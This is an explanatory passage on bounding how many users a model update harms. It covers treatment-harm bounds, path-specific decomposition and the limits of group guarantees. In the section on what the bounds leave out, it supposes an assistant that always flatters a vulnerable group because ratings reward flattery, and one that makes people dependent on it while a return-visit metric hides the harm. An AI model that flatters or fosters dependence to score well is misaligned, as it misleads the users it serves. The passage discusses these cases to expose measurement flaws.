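Knowing more about the users can narrow the range of possible harm. Suppose a rare group makes up 10% of users, and the old version helps 80% of people both inside and outside the group. The new version helps 90% of the majority but only 10% of the rare group, so the overall average still rises to 82%. The update then harms between 70% and 80% of the rare group and at most 10% of the majority. Overall, it harms between 7% and 17% of users, whereas the overall averages alone could not show that it harmed anyone. If the developer kept the old version for the rare group, the range would be 0% to 9%. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*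 (2025) also splits people by known traits to tighten such bounds, and credits the bounds that don't use traits to Gadbury and colleagues (2004).

Kallus applied the method to a French experiment on job counselling for unemployed people. Moving people from private to public counselling slightly raised the share who found work within six months. Without information about the participants, the data were consistent with no harm to anyone. When Kallus included their characteristics, the lower bound on the share harmed rose above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so some people would have found work under private counselling but not under public counselling. The method can't identify them individually, but Kallus suggests starting with the kinds of people for whom the average effect is negative.

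Developers of assistants can partly avoid this problem by generating both versions' answers to the same message and having a judge compare them. This shows how often the new answer is worse by that judge's standards. But a person who acts on one answer can't also experience the results of acting on the other, so developers can only estimate a range for how often the new version leads to worse effects on health, money or relationships.

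The total can also hide harms that are offset by benefits. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) separates a treatment's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate step, such as a drug's toxicity. In one of the paper's examples, the direct effect harms half the population and the indirect effect harms the other half. A benefit through the other route offsets each harm, so nobody is worse off overall.

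The same could happen with an assistant that gives better advice but makes people less willing to consult anyone else. Knowing that the two effects cancel out would help a developer who could keep the first and remove the second. Yan and colleagues can also only bound these fractions, and they need stronger assumptions than a randomised trial provides, because randomising which version of the assistant people use doesn't randomise how much they come to depend on it.

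### What the bounds leave out

The group guarantees apply only to groups the developer has named and can recognise. A named group's average can hide harm to an unnamed group within it, just as the population average can hide harm to a rare group. If people with a particular disability make up 2% of a named group, their average regret could be up to 50 times that of the whole group.

Misleading ratings are worse, because the guarantee can then harm the group. Suppose 80% of a vulnerable group would choose a flattering answer over an honest one. If the KL limit permits a policy that always flatters, that policy beats one that is always honest by a margin of 0.6 (80% minus 20%). GLHF's theorem then rules out the honest policy with high probability whenever its error bound is below 0.6. More data tightens the bound and moves the policy closer to what the group chooses. Kallus's bounds avoid this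 only if the developer measures the harm that matters. If the recorded outcome is whether users came back the next day, an assistant that makes people dependent on it will appear to harm fewer of them.

GLHF's guarantee also covers only the one prompt it was trained on. Every new question would need its own set of comparisons, so the theorem is better suited to a few high-stakes questions that many people ask than to an assistant that can receive any message. Latham and Moharrami's floor covers a whole collection of prompts, but it may no longer hold if the mix changes. If a group asks mostly about recipes during training and mostly about medication a year later, the certified average still mostly reflects the recipe questions.

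Finally, the people in a group can change. GLHF's theorem assumes that the users who supply comparisons come from the same population as those who will use the assistant. Suppose a group is guaranteed an average utility of 0.61, and newcomers with unknown preferences then replace a random fifth of its members. The newcomers might get nothing from the assistant, so the guarantee falls to 0.49. Kallus similarly points out that if some kinds of people never enrol in a trial, the bounds describe only those who did. A developer can correct for this by reweighting if known traits explain who is missing. But if people stay away for unrecorded reasons, as someone in a mental health crisis might, reweighting can't recover what would have happened to them.
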